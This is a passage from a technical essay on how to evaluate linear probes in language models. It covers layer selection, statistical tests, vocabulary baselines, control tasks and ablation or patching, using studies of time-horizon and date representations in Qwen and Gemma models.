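The choice of token affected the accuracy of the time-horizon probes more than the choice of layer within the plateau did. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues probed the last token of the answer instead of the closing newline, the best accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%, or roughly seven more correct predictions out of 120. Layers within the plateau differ by at most four correct predictions.

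The difference between the average long-term and near-term activations also grew, from a length of 2.62 to 30.30. The researchers describe the earlier vector as essentially noise, but the probe was right about 93% of the time, so attention must have carried a weaker version of the signal to the newline. They don't report which layer was best at that position. It may have been a different one, which would have changed the answer about where the model represents time.

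In another part of the study, the layer at which the model's choice appears shifts by more than half the depth of the network when the position changes. The researchers plotted activations from investment questions according to whether the model chose the short-term or the long-term option. At the last token before the choice, the two groups begin to separate at around layer 21 and are separate by layer 24. At the newline that opens the model's turn, they are already separable at layer 0. These plots use principal components instead of probes, and the researchers treat them as descriptive.

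To cover both choices, a researcher can train probes at several positions and show the results in a layer-by-position grid. But picking the best cell brings back selection bias, with many more cells to choose from.

### A second signal in the same layers

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' probes for the reliability of a chain of reasoning are also accurate in the upper layers. To train them, the researchers built 1,250 chains of mathematical reasoning with two to four steps and inserted an error into some of them. The probes had to tell whether the reasoning up to a given step contained an error. The researchers had 3,550 steps in all, reduced the activations to 50 principal components, and used ten-fold cross-validation. These are the accuracies for nine of the 15 layers they sampled:

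| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 25 | 31 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 82.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 91.7 |

Accuracy barely changes from layer 19 to layer 31, but its highest value is at layer 25, right next to the peak for time horizons. (The two may not even be neighbours, because this table runs to layer 36 and may number the layers differently from the horizon curve.)

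The time and error probes peak in nearby layers, but their directions are almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.05 and 0.09 at the layers the researchers list. The peaks alone are therefore weak evidence that one small part of the network handles both time and errors. The researchers suggest that the region has a general role in monitoring the model's own reasoning. A simpler explanation is that many properties of a text are easiest to read in the upper half of the network.

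A researcher could test this explanation by training probes for several unrelated labels, such as the topic or formality of each answer, on the same 300 pairs and at the same token. If all the accuracy curves rose and flattened together, their shape would reflect the model and the probing method. If the horizon curve differed from the others in a repeatable way, that difference would be better evidence about how the model represents time.

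### Finding the plateau and testing the peak

Several better summaries need only a table of results, with a row for each test text, a column for each layer, and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong. To find the layers that the data can't separate from the best:

1. Train and score a probe at every layer with the same split, choosing each layer's penalty within the training data.
2. Find the layer with the most correct answers.
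3. Compare it with every other layer using McNemar's test, with the threshold divided by the number of comparisons.
4. Report all the layers that don't differ significantly from the best.

For Qwen3-4B, this set includes layers 17 to 35 and may include some earlier ones. The layers in a wide set aren't necessarily equally good, because a small test set will make almost any plateau look wide.

The bootstrap shows how easily the peak could have been at another layer. In its quick version, a researcher draws 60 test pairs at random from the original 60, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher finds the most accurate layer on this sample, then repeats the process thousands of times and counts how often each layer comes first. These counts give a distribution for the peak.

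With so few errors, however, the quick version of the bootstrap is overconfident. Suppose the five texts in the five-to-none split come from five different pairs. Layer 26 will then be ahead in every sample that includes at least one of those pairs, which is 99.5% of samples, even though the same data gave p = 0.0625. The bootstrap can only resample errors that have already occurred, so it cannot produce a text that layer 26 gets wrong and the other layer gets right.

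A slower version avoids much of this problem by training new probes each time:

1. Draw 300 pairs with replacement from all 300. About 190 different pairs will be in the sample, and about 110 will be left out.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the sampled pairs.
3. Score all the probes on the pairs left out, and record the best layer. If several tie, split the credit between them.
4. Repeat about 200 times and plot how often each layer came first.

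This takes 7,200 fits, plus any needed to choose penalties, but they all use stored activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a bootstrap over pairs, with 10,000 samples, in an experiment that replaced activations, but they didn't report one for the peak of the probe curve.

### Onset and gain per layer

The onset layer is the first to reach a chosen accuracy. The researcher should fix this threshold before looking at the curve, require the next few layers to stay above it, and repeat the calculation on the bootstrap samples to get a range. The choice of threshold can determine which layer counts as the onset. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count accuracy above 70% as a strong signal, which would put the onset for Qwen3-4B at layer 0. They give layer 17 instead, which is about where accuracy passes 95%. They also say that all their methods show no signal in roughly the first 15 layers, which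 is inconsistent with a probe accuracy of 80% at layer 0.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) choose the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most from the previous layer, so they don't need a threshold. For truthfulness, this is layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. The score measures how far activations extend along the probe's direction, so part of a sudden rise could come from the activation vectors getting longer. Applying the same rule to accuracy would avoid this problem, but with 120 texts, the largest rise between layers could easily be noise.

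Instead of relying on one step, a researcher can spread the credit over all of them. Ian Tenney and colleagues popularised this approach in 2019 with their work on BERT. They trained each probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers up to a given one, so that its score showed what the model had made available so far. The gain from adding layer L, and the average layer weighted by these gains, are

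gain at L = score with layers 0 to L − score with layers 0 to L−1

average layer = Σ (L × gain at L) / Σ (gain at L)

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses a cruder version, averaging the layer numbers weighted by the plain accuracy of a separate probe at each layer. This average varies little, because even a layer at chance gets a weight of 50%. If accuracy is the same at all 36 layers, numbered from 0, the average is 17.5.

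These summaries can give very different depths for the same curve. The Qwen3-4B values below that depend on the whole curve are rough estimates, based on the assumption that accuracy rises linearly from 80% at layer 0 to 95% at layer 17, then linearly to 99.2% at layer 26, and stays constant after that.

| Summary | Layer |
|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 26 |
| Not significantly different from the highest | 17 to 35, perhaps more |
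| First above 95% | About 17 |
| First above 70% | 0 |
| Average weighted by accuracy | About 18 |
| Average weighted by gain over layer 0 | About 12 |
| Average weighted by gain over chance | About 5 |

The last row is so low because layer 0 already accounts for 30 of the 49 points by which the best layer beats chance.

### Choosing a layer on validation data

Anyone using a probe has to pick a layer, even if the data aren't enough to identify the best one. The safe way is to choose it using validation data that are separate from the training and test examples.

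Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, did this with probes for whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Their English data had 54 queries, which they divided into five folds, keeping all the passages for a query together. For each test fold, they split the other queries into training and validation groups. They fitted probes at every layer with 13 penalty strengths, kept the layer and penalty that did best on the validation queries, and scored that probe on the test fold. (This is nested cross-validation with a single split inside each fold.)

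They also calculated an "oracle" score by choosing the layer on the test data, to see how much this improved on choosing it on the validation data. They measured agreement with human judges by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across six models and three versions of the task, the oracle score was higher by 0.013 on average, and the two scores were identical in six of the 18 cases. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B on the four-grade version, where the validation choice gave 0.322 and the oracle gave 0.359.

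For the Qwen3-4B data, the same approach would mean taking a validation set from the 240 training pairs and leaving the 60 test pairs alone until the end. The validation scores would probably be so close that the chosen layer changed from one split to the next. This would do little harm to a probe meant for sorting texts, since any layer on the plateau would work almost as well. (The best layer for steering the model is a separate question.)

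When layers tie, a fixed rule prevents the researcher from choosing the one they prefer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold. A researcher who wants an early layer could take the earliest one whose AUROC doesn't differ significantly from the best.

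Bernardelle and colleagues also identified the best layer for each query separately. These layers were spread over the second half of the network, and they varied more when only passages that clearly answered the query counted as relevant. Some of this spread must be noise, since each query has only about 200 passages. But if queries do peak at different depths, the layer that is best on average may not be the best for many individual queries. The ten contrasts in the time-horizon data could differ in the same way, but the current test set is too small to tell.

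## Is the probe reading time or only the words that express it?

A model computes its activations from the words in its input, so a probe for time always depends on words. The question is whether it needs any information beyond which words are present. A probe that labels a text "far" whenever it contains "year" would be right about "Technologies that matter in 20 years" but wrong about "Print the 20-year plan", which is a task for the next five minutes.

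### Separation at layer 0

Explicit pairs make it very easy for the probe to rely on the words alone. In the pair about innovation from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the probe reads the activation at "quarter" or "years", and the vectors for these two words already differ before the first layer.

The principal component analysis suggests that this pair is typical, because vocabulary separates near from far in the explicit pairs at layer 0. The L2 penalty favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, so a probe trained on explicit pairs will tend to pick up the vocabulary first, even if the activations also contain a subtler signal.

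The implicit pairs have no time words, yet a probe reaches about 80% accuracy on them at layer 0. Whether "layer 0" means the embeddings or the output of the first layer, the model has had at most one layer to combine the words, so the probe probably relies on other individual words that serve as cues, such as "troubleshooting" or "development".

These cues aren't necessarily spurious. Development usually takes longer than troubleshooting, and the model may store that fact in the words' vectors. But the 80% accuracy doesn't show that the model computes the time horizon of a whole plan.

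The later rise to 99.2% doesn't show it either, because attention can pool cues from several words. If each word pointed to the right label 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three words would be right 90% of the time and a vote of five words 94%. Word cues in real sentences aren't independent, but accuracy could still rise a lot across layers without the model using word order or grammar.

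### Shuffled labels

As their main control, Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained ten probes per layer on randomly permuted labels. These probes scored about 50% at every layer. The researchers conclude that the real probes' signal is "a learned property of the temporal concept".

The control rules out some mistakes. The shuffled scores show that a probe's ability to fit random training labels doesn't carry over to the test texts. They would also expose some leaks, such as accidentally scoring the probes on their training texts, which would push the shuffled probes' scores close to 100%. However, the control can't detect stock phrases that appear in both the training and test texts, because shuffling breaks the link between a phrase and its label.

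The shuffled-label control does not detect vocabulary shortcuts. A program with no access to activations could learn only which label goes with "quarter" and which with "years", and it would still sort many explicit pairs correctly. With shuffled labels, "quarter" would go with "near" about as often as with "far", so the program's accuracy would drop to 50% and it would pass the control as easily as a probe that had found a concept of time.

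*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probes for ten emotions. Its best probe scored 63.6%, 53 points above its shuffled-label control at 10.6%. But a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 54.6%, so word frequencies alone were enough to gain 44 of those 53 points.

The ten shuffled probes at layer 26 probably also explain why the Qwen3-4B study's signal of 52.3 points above chance implies a baseline of about 46.9% instead of 50%. Between them they made 1,200 test predictions. If 562 were correct, their accuracy was 46.8%, which is 52.3 points below the real probe's 119 out of 120. (One shuffled probe couldn't produce this figure: with 56 correct answers the gap would be 52.5 points, and with 57 it would be 51.7.)

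A probe trained on random labels can score below 50% when the data are balanced. Suppose the researchers shuffled all 600 labels, 300 of each kind, before splitting them. If 245 of the 480 training labels were "near", only 55 of the 120 test labels would be. A probe that learned only that "near" was more common would always predict "near" and score 55/120, or 45.8%. An excess of "far" training labels would lower the score in the same way. Over many shuffles, always predicting the more common training label would score about 46.7% on average.

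Real probes also fit accidental patterns in the activations, so they should lose less than this. Chance could explain the rest, since the standard error for 1,200 independent predictions is 1.4 points and 46.8% is only about two standard errors below 50%. The theoretical baseline of 50% is safer and gives a signal of 49.2 points.

### Predicting the label from the text alone

A more direct test for a vocabulary shortcut is to train a classifier on the words and leave out the language model. A common method is TF-IDF, which gives each word in a text the score

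score = count in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

so that words found everywhere count for little. A logistic regression on these scores, trained and tested on the same pairs as the probe, would show how much of the 99.2% is available without any activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no such baseline for their probes.

In other studies, word baselines have often performed nearly as well as the probes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from recall to creation. *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicts which capabilities a query requires, on three axes at once. It also includes 220 queries with misleading surface cues.

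| Study | Label | Words only | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Encoding to Generation* | Ten emotions | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* | Six levels of thinking | 73% | 90% |
| *Structured but Silent*, ordinary queries | Required capabilities | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| *Structured but Silent*, misleading queries | Required capabilities | 38.6% | 60.5% |

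The misleading queries are the most informative. The probe beats the word counts by a wider margin on these queries, so it must use information that the counts don't capture. It also loses a third of its accuracy on them, which suggests that it partly relies on the same surface cues, unless those queries are harder. A similar test for horizons would need near-term texts with long-term vocabulary, such as "Print the 20-year plan", and long-term texts with near-term vocabulary.

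For some labels, a probe on activations does barely better than a classifier that uses only word frequencies. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probes for Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The project behind the Qwen3-4B study found the same problem in its own work. According to *What is temporal awareness?*, the function's name and inputs predicted the outcome of one code-writing test as well as the model's activations did, although the test had seemed to show the model planning ahead. A good function name often indicates what the code will do, so activations that predict the later code may only reflect the name, which is already in the prompt. The project says it now runs a "baseline staircase" on every probe.

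*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used an even simpler baseline to check for planning. It trained linear probes to predict the token several places ahead and compared them with a predictor that used only how common each token was. On general text, the probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than this predictor at any layer of the three models.

When training data are scarce, a low score from a word-count baseline doesn't show that the probe reads more than vocabulary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUC of 0.904 with about 5,000 training labels and 0.836 with 500. A word-count classifier trained on 480 horizon texts can't use a word that appears only in the test set. The language model's vectors place that word near similar ones, so a probe can classify the text correctly and still be using only vocabulary. A fairer baseline would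 average the model's input embeddings over all the tokens in an answer, which keeps the word similarities and discards the order.

A strong word baseline isn't conclusive either, since it shows how well words alone can predict the label, not whether the probe uses them. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) traced its probes' predictions back to individual tokens. The predictions relied partly on words that often appear with a relation without expressing it, such as "bridge", but the study concluded that such cues weren't the main basis for them.

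### Untrained networks

Another baseline is a network with the same architecture but random weights. If probes do as well on this network as on the trained one, their accuracy doesn't depend on anything the layers learned.

A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.6% on the second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used the same word vectors. Random layers still mix in information from neighbouring words without erasing the identity of the word itself.

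The gap is wider for labels that depend on how words relate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the layers above them with random matrices. A probe classifying the relation between two phrases reached 55.8% accuracy with the word vectors alone, 68.9% with the random second layer and 77.0% with the trained second layer. The random layer therefore provided more than half of the trained layer's gain over the word vectors.

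Qwen3-4B would need a similar test, with its trained embeddings and 36 random layers. In Voita and Titov's random networks, the two layers gave the same results. If probe accuracy also stayed flat across the layers of a random Qwen3-4B but rose up to layer 17 in the trained model, the rise would be due to training. It could still come from better encoding of tone or topic rather than time, since training improves those too.

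### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed. If "dog" happened to draw "verb", every "dog" in the training and test data counted as a verb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They then computed

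selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network was much better at memorising words, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Even so, 71.2% with 45 possible tags is a lot of memorisation for a linear probe.

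The layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and that the probe uses this. Accuracy at reading time could peak at a particular layer for the same reason. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check for this at each layer by training a linear map from the activations back to the model's input embeddings and measuring how often the closest embedding belongs to the right token.

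For explicit horizons, a control task could give each time expression a random label and use that label in every text where the expression occurs. "This quarter" and "in 20 years" might both get a 1, and "next week" a 0. Shuffling the labels would instead break the link between labels and expressions. If a probe could predict the random labels in new sentences, it could also have solved the real task by memorising a list of expressions.

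*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will work. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One of its controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

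The same shuffle would fail on ordinary explicit pairs, because if every text with "this quarter" is labelled "near", shuffling the labels among those texts changes nothing. Separating a time horizon from the expression that states it requires texts in which the same expression appears with both labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure because random labels may not isolate the probe's own contribution. The activations may also make words easy to identify. One probe in the study scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the study's tests indicated the opposite. The objection is a problem for ranking probes but matters less for a vocabulary check, which is meant to detect whether words are easy to identify.

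### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure of how easily a probe learns the labels. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In their "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of labels at full price, which is one bit each for near and far. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

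description length = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all the later labels. A label that the probe predicted with a probability of 0.95 costs 0.07 bits. One to which it gave a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Suppose a sender transmits 480 horizon labels, the first 30 at one bit each. If the probe typically gives the right label a probability of 0.7 for the next 30 texts, 0.8 for the next 60, 0.9 for the next 120 and 0.95 for the last 240, the total is about 101 bits, compared with 480 without the probe. A probe that needed most of the data before it improved would have a longer code, even if it ended up equally accurate.

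Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's word-vector layer, a neural-network probe was more accurate on the random control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code correctly favored the real task, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random labels. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1's code was consistently shorter. The measure might therefore help distinguish layers on the Qwen3-4B plateau, although Voita and Titov had about 950,000 training words, and it may be much less stable with 480 texts.

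A short code doesn't rule out a vocabulary shortcut. The rule "quarter means near, years means far" is very easy to learn, so explicit pairs would produce a very short code even at layer 0. Comparing the code length from layer 26 with that from averaged embeddings is more informative.

### Changing the time expressions

A researcher can test whether the probe has only memorised a list of expressions by holding some out, for example by putting every text with "quarter" or "decade" in the test set and training on the rest. A probe that does well on this test could still be relying on similar words, because a model's vector for "quarter" probably resembles its vector for "month".

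Numbers make the test harder. A probe that has learned only the units will rank "600 weeks" as shorter than "2 years", although 600 weeks is about eleven and a half years. The probe can order such phrases correctly only if the activations combine the number with the unit, because neither alone gives the duration.

Minimal pairs address a different problem, which is that the two answers in the "this quarter" example also differ in their other words. One is about shipping products and the other is about technologies that matter. "Technologies that matter this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years" differ only in the time phrase, so if the probe separates them, tone and topic can't be the reason. The probe could still rely on the wording of the time phrase alone, so minimal pairs work best alongside held-out expressions.

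Van Adrichem and colleagues built minimal pairs for tense from 12 templates, such as "The mood was/is celebratory in [year]", with years from 1900 to 2250. They measured the probability the models gave each sentence and trained no probes. The probabilities of the past and present versions both rose as the year approached the end of the training data, then dropped sharply. The researchers link this to how words and years occur together in the training text. Even a perfectly matched pair can therefore reflect word frequency.

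Rios-Sialer and colleagues have a data set of near-minimal pairs without time words. It contrasts short-term goals, such as "cook a warm dinner for the family", with long-term ones, such as "become a top chef in the city", in prompts with the same template and number of tokens. They used it for other experiments, but it would be a good test for the layer-26 probe because both goals in a pair belong to the same area of life. It isn't a perfect test because, as they acknowledge, the long-term goals tend to use the vocabulary of achievement.

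### From implicit to explicit pairs

The best evidence against a keyword shortcut is the transfer test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes on implicit pairs and tested them on explicit pairs. Accuracy stayed close to the implicit test score at every layer and was above 95% at layer 26. Because the training pairs contained no time words, the researchers conclude that the probes found a temporal direction rather than features of a particular vocabulary.

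The result makes it very unlikely that the probe relies on a memorised list of time words. Unlike the 99.2%, it also can't have been inflated by the choice of layer 26, because the explicit texts were not used to make that choice.

The explicit and implicit data sets may share vocabulary that isn't about time. Without their time phrases, the answers in the explicit example become "Products we can ship" and "Technologies that matter", and the first still sounds more tactical than the second. The explicit topics include vision, strategy formation and crisis response, while the implicit contrasts include tactical versus strategic and crisis versus foundation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote both sets, and it may describe long-term options in similar language each time. A probe that separates strategic from tactical language could therefore transfer between the sets just as well as a probe for time.

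The close match at every layer adds to this doubt because it includes layer 0. The researchers don't give a transfer score for that layer, but if that score is close to the 80% on implicit pairs, much of the transfer is possible before the model has combined the words into a plan.

Two edits to the explicit pairs would help answer this. The first is to delete the time phrases and score the answers again. If accuracy stays near 95%, the probe doesn't need the stated time. The second is to change only the time phrase. If the layer-26 probe sorts these minimal pairs correctly, it responds to stated durations even though it never trained on any, and shared strategic vocabulary can't explain that.

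A probe trained on explicit pairs needs the reverse test, on implicit pairs. New explicit pairs contain the same kinds of keyword as the training pairs, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show whether the probe reads time or only the keywords. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their steering vector from implicit pairs because one built from explicit pairs would partly encode vocabulary. They don't report the reverse transfer, though Mráz and Shenk's design allows it by using explicit questions for training and implicit ones for testing.

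If a probe trained on explicit pairs scored well on implicit pairs, it must have learned more than time words, although shared strategic vocabulary could again explain the score. If it scored 50%, the same layer could still contain a direction that works for both data sets. The probe might have missed it because time words are such an easy cue that training is unlikely to find anything subtler. Training on a mixture of explicit and implicit pairs would be a better way to look for that direction.

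## Does the model use the information that the probe reads?

A probe could pass every check for vocabulary shortcuts and still read information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a direction from an activation. If u is a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights, the edited activation is

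h′ = h − (u·h)u

which has no component along u. To remove several dimensions at once, the researcher stacks perpendicular unit vectors as the rows of a matrix U and computes h − UᵀUh. If accuracy falls much further than it does with random subspaces of the same size, the model needs something in that subspace. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or at other token positions.

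Steering adds a vector v with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If the output changes in the expected way, the direction can influence the model. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

Activation patching uses two prompts that lead to different answers, such as the same choice with a deadline of six months and of ten years. The researcher runs the first ("clean") prompt, saves an activation, and inserts it into a run of the second ("corrupted") prompt. The output measure m is often the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. Then

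recovery = (m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

If m is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after patching, recovery is 2.4/4, or 60%. The researcher can also insert the corrupted activation into the clean run and measure how much of the difference disappears, which is called noising. The two methods can give different results if two components carry the same information, because corrupting one of them may do little harm, although restoring either one would recover most of the answer.

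### Removing the day of the year

*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reports an ablation test on questions such as how many days lie between March 15 and June 22. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, answered 42% of them correctly.

Their probe uses ridge regression to predict two numbers for day d of the year:

sin(2πd/365) and cos(2πd/365)

Together these place the days on a circle, so December 31 is next to January 1. The researchers fitted the probe to 3,650 prompts, ten for each day. At layer 1, its R² on held-out prompts was 0.98. They call layer 1 the probe's peak, although R² varied by only 0.004 across the first four layers.

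Fadnavis and colleagues then searched the same layer for a subspace that the model needs, using a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). In the standard method, as *MIB* (2025) describes it, researchers swap two prompts' activations within a subspace, and adjust the subspace until the model gives the answer that the swap should produce. Their variant removes the subspace instead, and they adjusted it over 400 training steps. They say they minimised the model's loss on the correct answer, which would find a subspace that can be removed without harm. But the final losses they report are below −70, which is impossible for a negative log probability, so they presumably flipped the sign and maximised the loss.

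These are the results for Gemma 2 2B at layer 1:

| Removed from the activation | Dimensions | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share of the activation's length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 4 | 0.04 | 4.1% |
| Probe's subspace | 4 | 0.6 | 3.1% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 50 | 11.5 | 57.8% |
| First principal components | 4 | 18.5 | Not reported |
| Subspace found by the search | 4 | 42.0 | 19.4% |

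Removing the probe's subspace made almost no difference to accuracy, while removing the optimised subspace reduced it to zero. The optimised subspace was fitted on 232 questions and tested on 100 others, so the drop isn't simply due to overfitting to particular questions.

Fadnavis and colleagues often report that the optimised subspace did 1,050 times as much damage as a random one. This ratio is 42 divided by 0.04, but the standard error of the 0.04 is 0.19, so the true ratio could be almost any large number. The 42-point difference is more reliable.

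It's less clear what the optimised subspace contains. With it removed, none of the model's answers started with a number, so the model wasn't just miscounting days. It might have lost the information that the question calls for a number. It could still produce numbers in other contexts, since its accuracy on simple sums and counting stayed at 100% after the same ablation. On date questions worded differently, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%, a much smaller drop than on the original questions. The subspace probably contains some information about durations and some about how the original questions were phrased.

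### How far apart are the two subspaces?

Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the probe's subspace and the optimised one. Two subspaces with k dimensions have k principal angles, each between 0° (a shared direction) and 90° (perpendicular directions). With the unit vectors of the two subspaces as rows of U and V,

mean angle = (1/k) × Σ arccos σᵢ

where the σᵢ are the singular values of UVᵀ. In a space with many dimensions, even random subspaces are nearly perpendicular. For d dimensions, the mean angle between them is about

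arccos √(k/d)

Measured by angle, the probe's subspace is about as far from the optimised one as a random subspace would be. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 dimensions, so two random four-dimensional subspaces are typically 87.6° apart. The probe's four-dimensional subspace was 87.9° from the optimised one. With two dimensions, the measured and random angles were both 88.3°. With six, the measured angle was 86.7° and the random angle was 87.1°.

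The researchers also explain why the two directions needn't match. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations, c their covariance with the label, and g the gradient of the model's output with respect to the activation. Then, for a single direction,

probe direction ∝ Σ⁻¹c

most damaging direction ≈ top eigenvector of the average of ggᵀ

The second formula is an approximation that assumes equal variance in every direction. Training a probe doesn't make its direction match the most damaging one, because the probe's direction depends only on the activations and labels, while the most damaging direction depends on how the later layers use the activations.

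Probe and DAS subspaces can still overlap in practice. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) fitted sine and cosine probes to Llama's activations during addition and found substantial overlap with DAS subspaces, both for addition and for cyclic concepts. By contrast, Fadnavis and colleagues found an angle of 88.1° for addition in Gemma 2 2B, based on 25 single-digit sums. The subspaces are therefore not always nearly perpendicular, even for closely related tasks.

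A subspace can also affect the output when its angle to the optimised subspace is near 90°. The first four principal components were 86.7° from the optimised subspace, within a degree of the random value, but removing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. This is possibly because Gemma's activations vary mostly along about 12 directions, so a slight overlap with one of them can have a large effect. The components might also affect the answer through information outside the optimised subspace. Either way, the ablation result is better evidence of use than the angle.

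### Doubts about the ablation results

The probe's subspace may have been a poor choice for ablation. Removing it shortened the activation less than removing a random subspace did, so the probe was reading directions in which the activations have small components. A weak ridge penalty can produce such a probe. In the study's checks with new data splits, λ was 1 and there were at least 2,190 training prompts, so λ/n was below 0.0005, far below the average variance per dimension of about 0.08. In Emneby and colleagues' birth-year experiment, swaps along the probe's direction worked only with a suitable penalty, so a stronger penalty might have changed the result for dates too.

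Another ablation makes this explanation less likely. Fadnavis and colleagues also used LEACE, a method designed to remove all linearly readable information about a label, and accuracy rose by one point. If LEACE worked as intended, the model didn't need any linear day-of-year signal in the edited activations.

The model could still have used the same signal at other positions. According to the implementation notes, the edit applies to the position just before the answer. If the probe ablation was also limited to that position, the information at the date tokens was unchanged, and attention in later layers could still retrieve it. The rest of the study is consistent with this. The attention heads that link dates about one or two months apart are mostly in layers 3 to 9, and removing the ten strongest reduced performance by 17.2 points. A gradient-based estimate of patching effects peaked at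 layer 24.

Optimising a subspace for maximum damage may select directions that push the activations outside their normal range, where the model fails for reasons unrelated to dates. Fadnavis and colleagues cite Grant and colleagues, who raise this concern about interventions in general. The optimised subspace also removed almost five times as much of the activation's length as a random one, so random subspaces are a weak control. The amount removed can't fully explain the damage, though, because removing the autoencoder features took away 57.8% of the length and lowered performance by only 11.5 points.

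The search doesn't always find the most damaging subspace either. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing four dimensions lowered the score by 44 points, but removing eight or 12 lowered it by only 33 and 35. A 12-dimensional subspace can contain the four-dimensional one, so a perfect search should have found 12 dimensions whose removal did about as much damage.

Swapping is a stricter test than removal because it has to produce a specific new answer. But a swap only helps locate the information if the subspace is small. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace, to look for the carry in addition. The resulting subspaces had about 2,100 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so even a successful swap would do little to show where in the activation the carry is.

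Optimised swaps can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. For example, one direction may vary with the date but have no influence on later layers, while another influences the answer but is usually constant. Swapping along a mixture of the two can make the answer depend on the date, because the first direction differs between dates and the second changes the output. The model normally uses neither direction to work out its answer from the date.

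### From 1.5 to 9 billion parameters

Fadnavis and colleagues repeated the search for a four-dimensional subspace in three more models:

| Model | Layer | Normal accuracy | Optimised subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0 | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

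In every model, a few optimised directions were enough to destroy performance on date questions. This comparison uses random subspaces as the control, not the probe's subspace, so it replicates only half of the Gemma 2 2B result. The researchers report the angles for the larger models only in their released data.

Before Pythia 1.4B's training began, the probe already had an R² of 0.956, and by the end of training it had reached 0.998. An untrained network can't calculate durations, so most of the probe's success must come from differences between the input tokens.

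### Steering and patching in Qwen3-4B

In the time-horizon study, Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by adding a "probe-derived" vector at different layers and strengths. They measured how strongly the model favoured a long-term completion over a short-term one. Without steering, the score was 0.17.

| Layer | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
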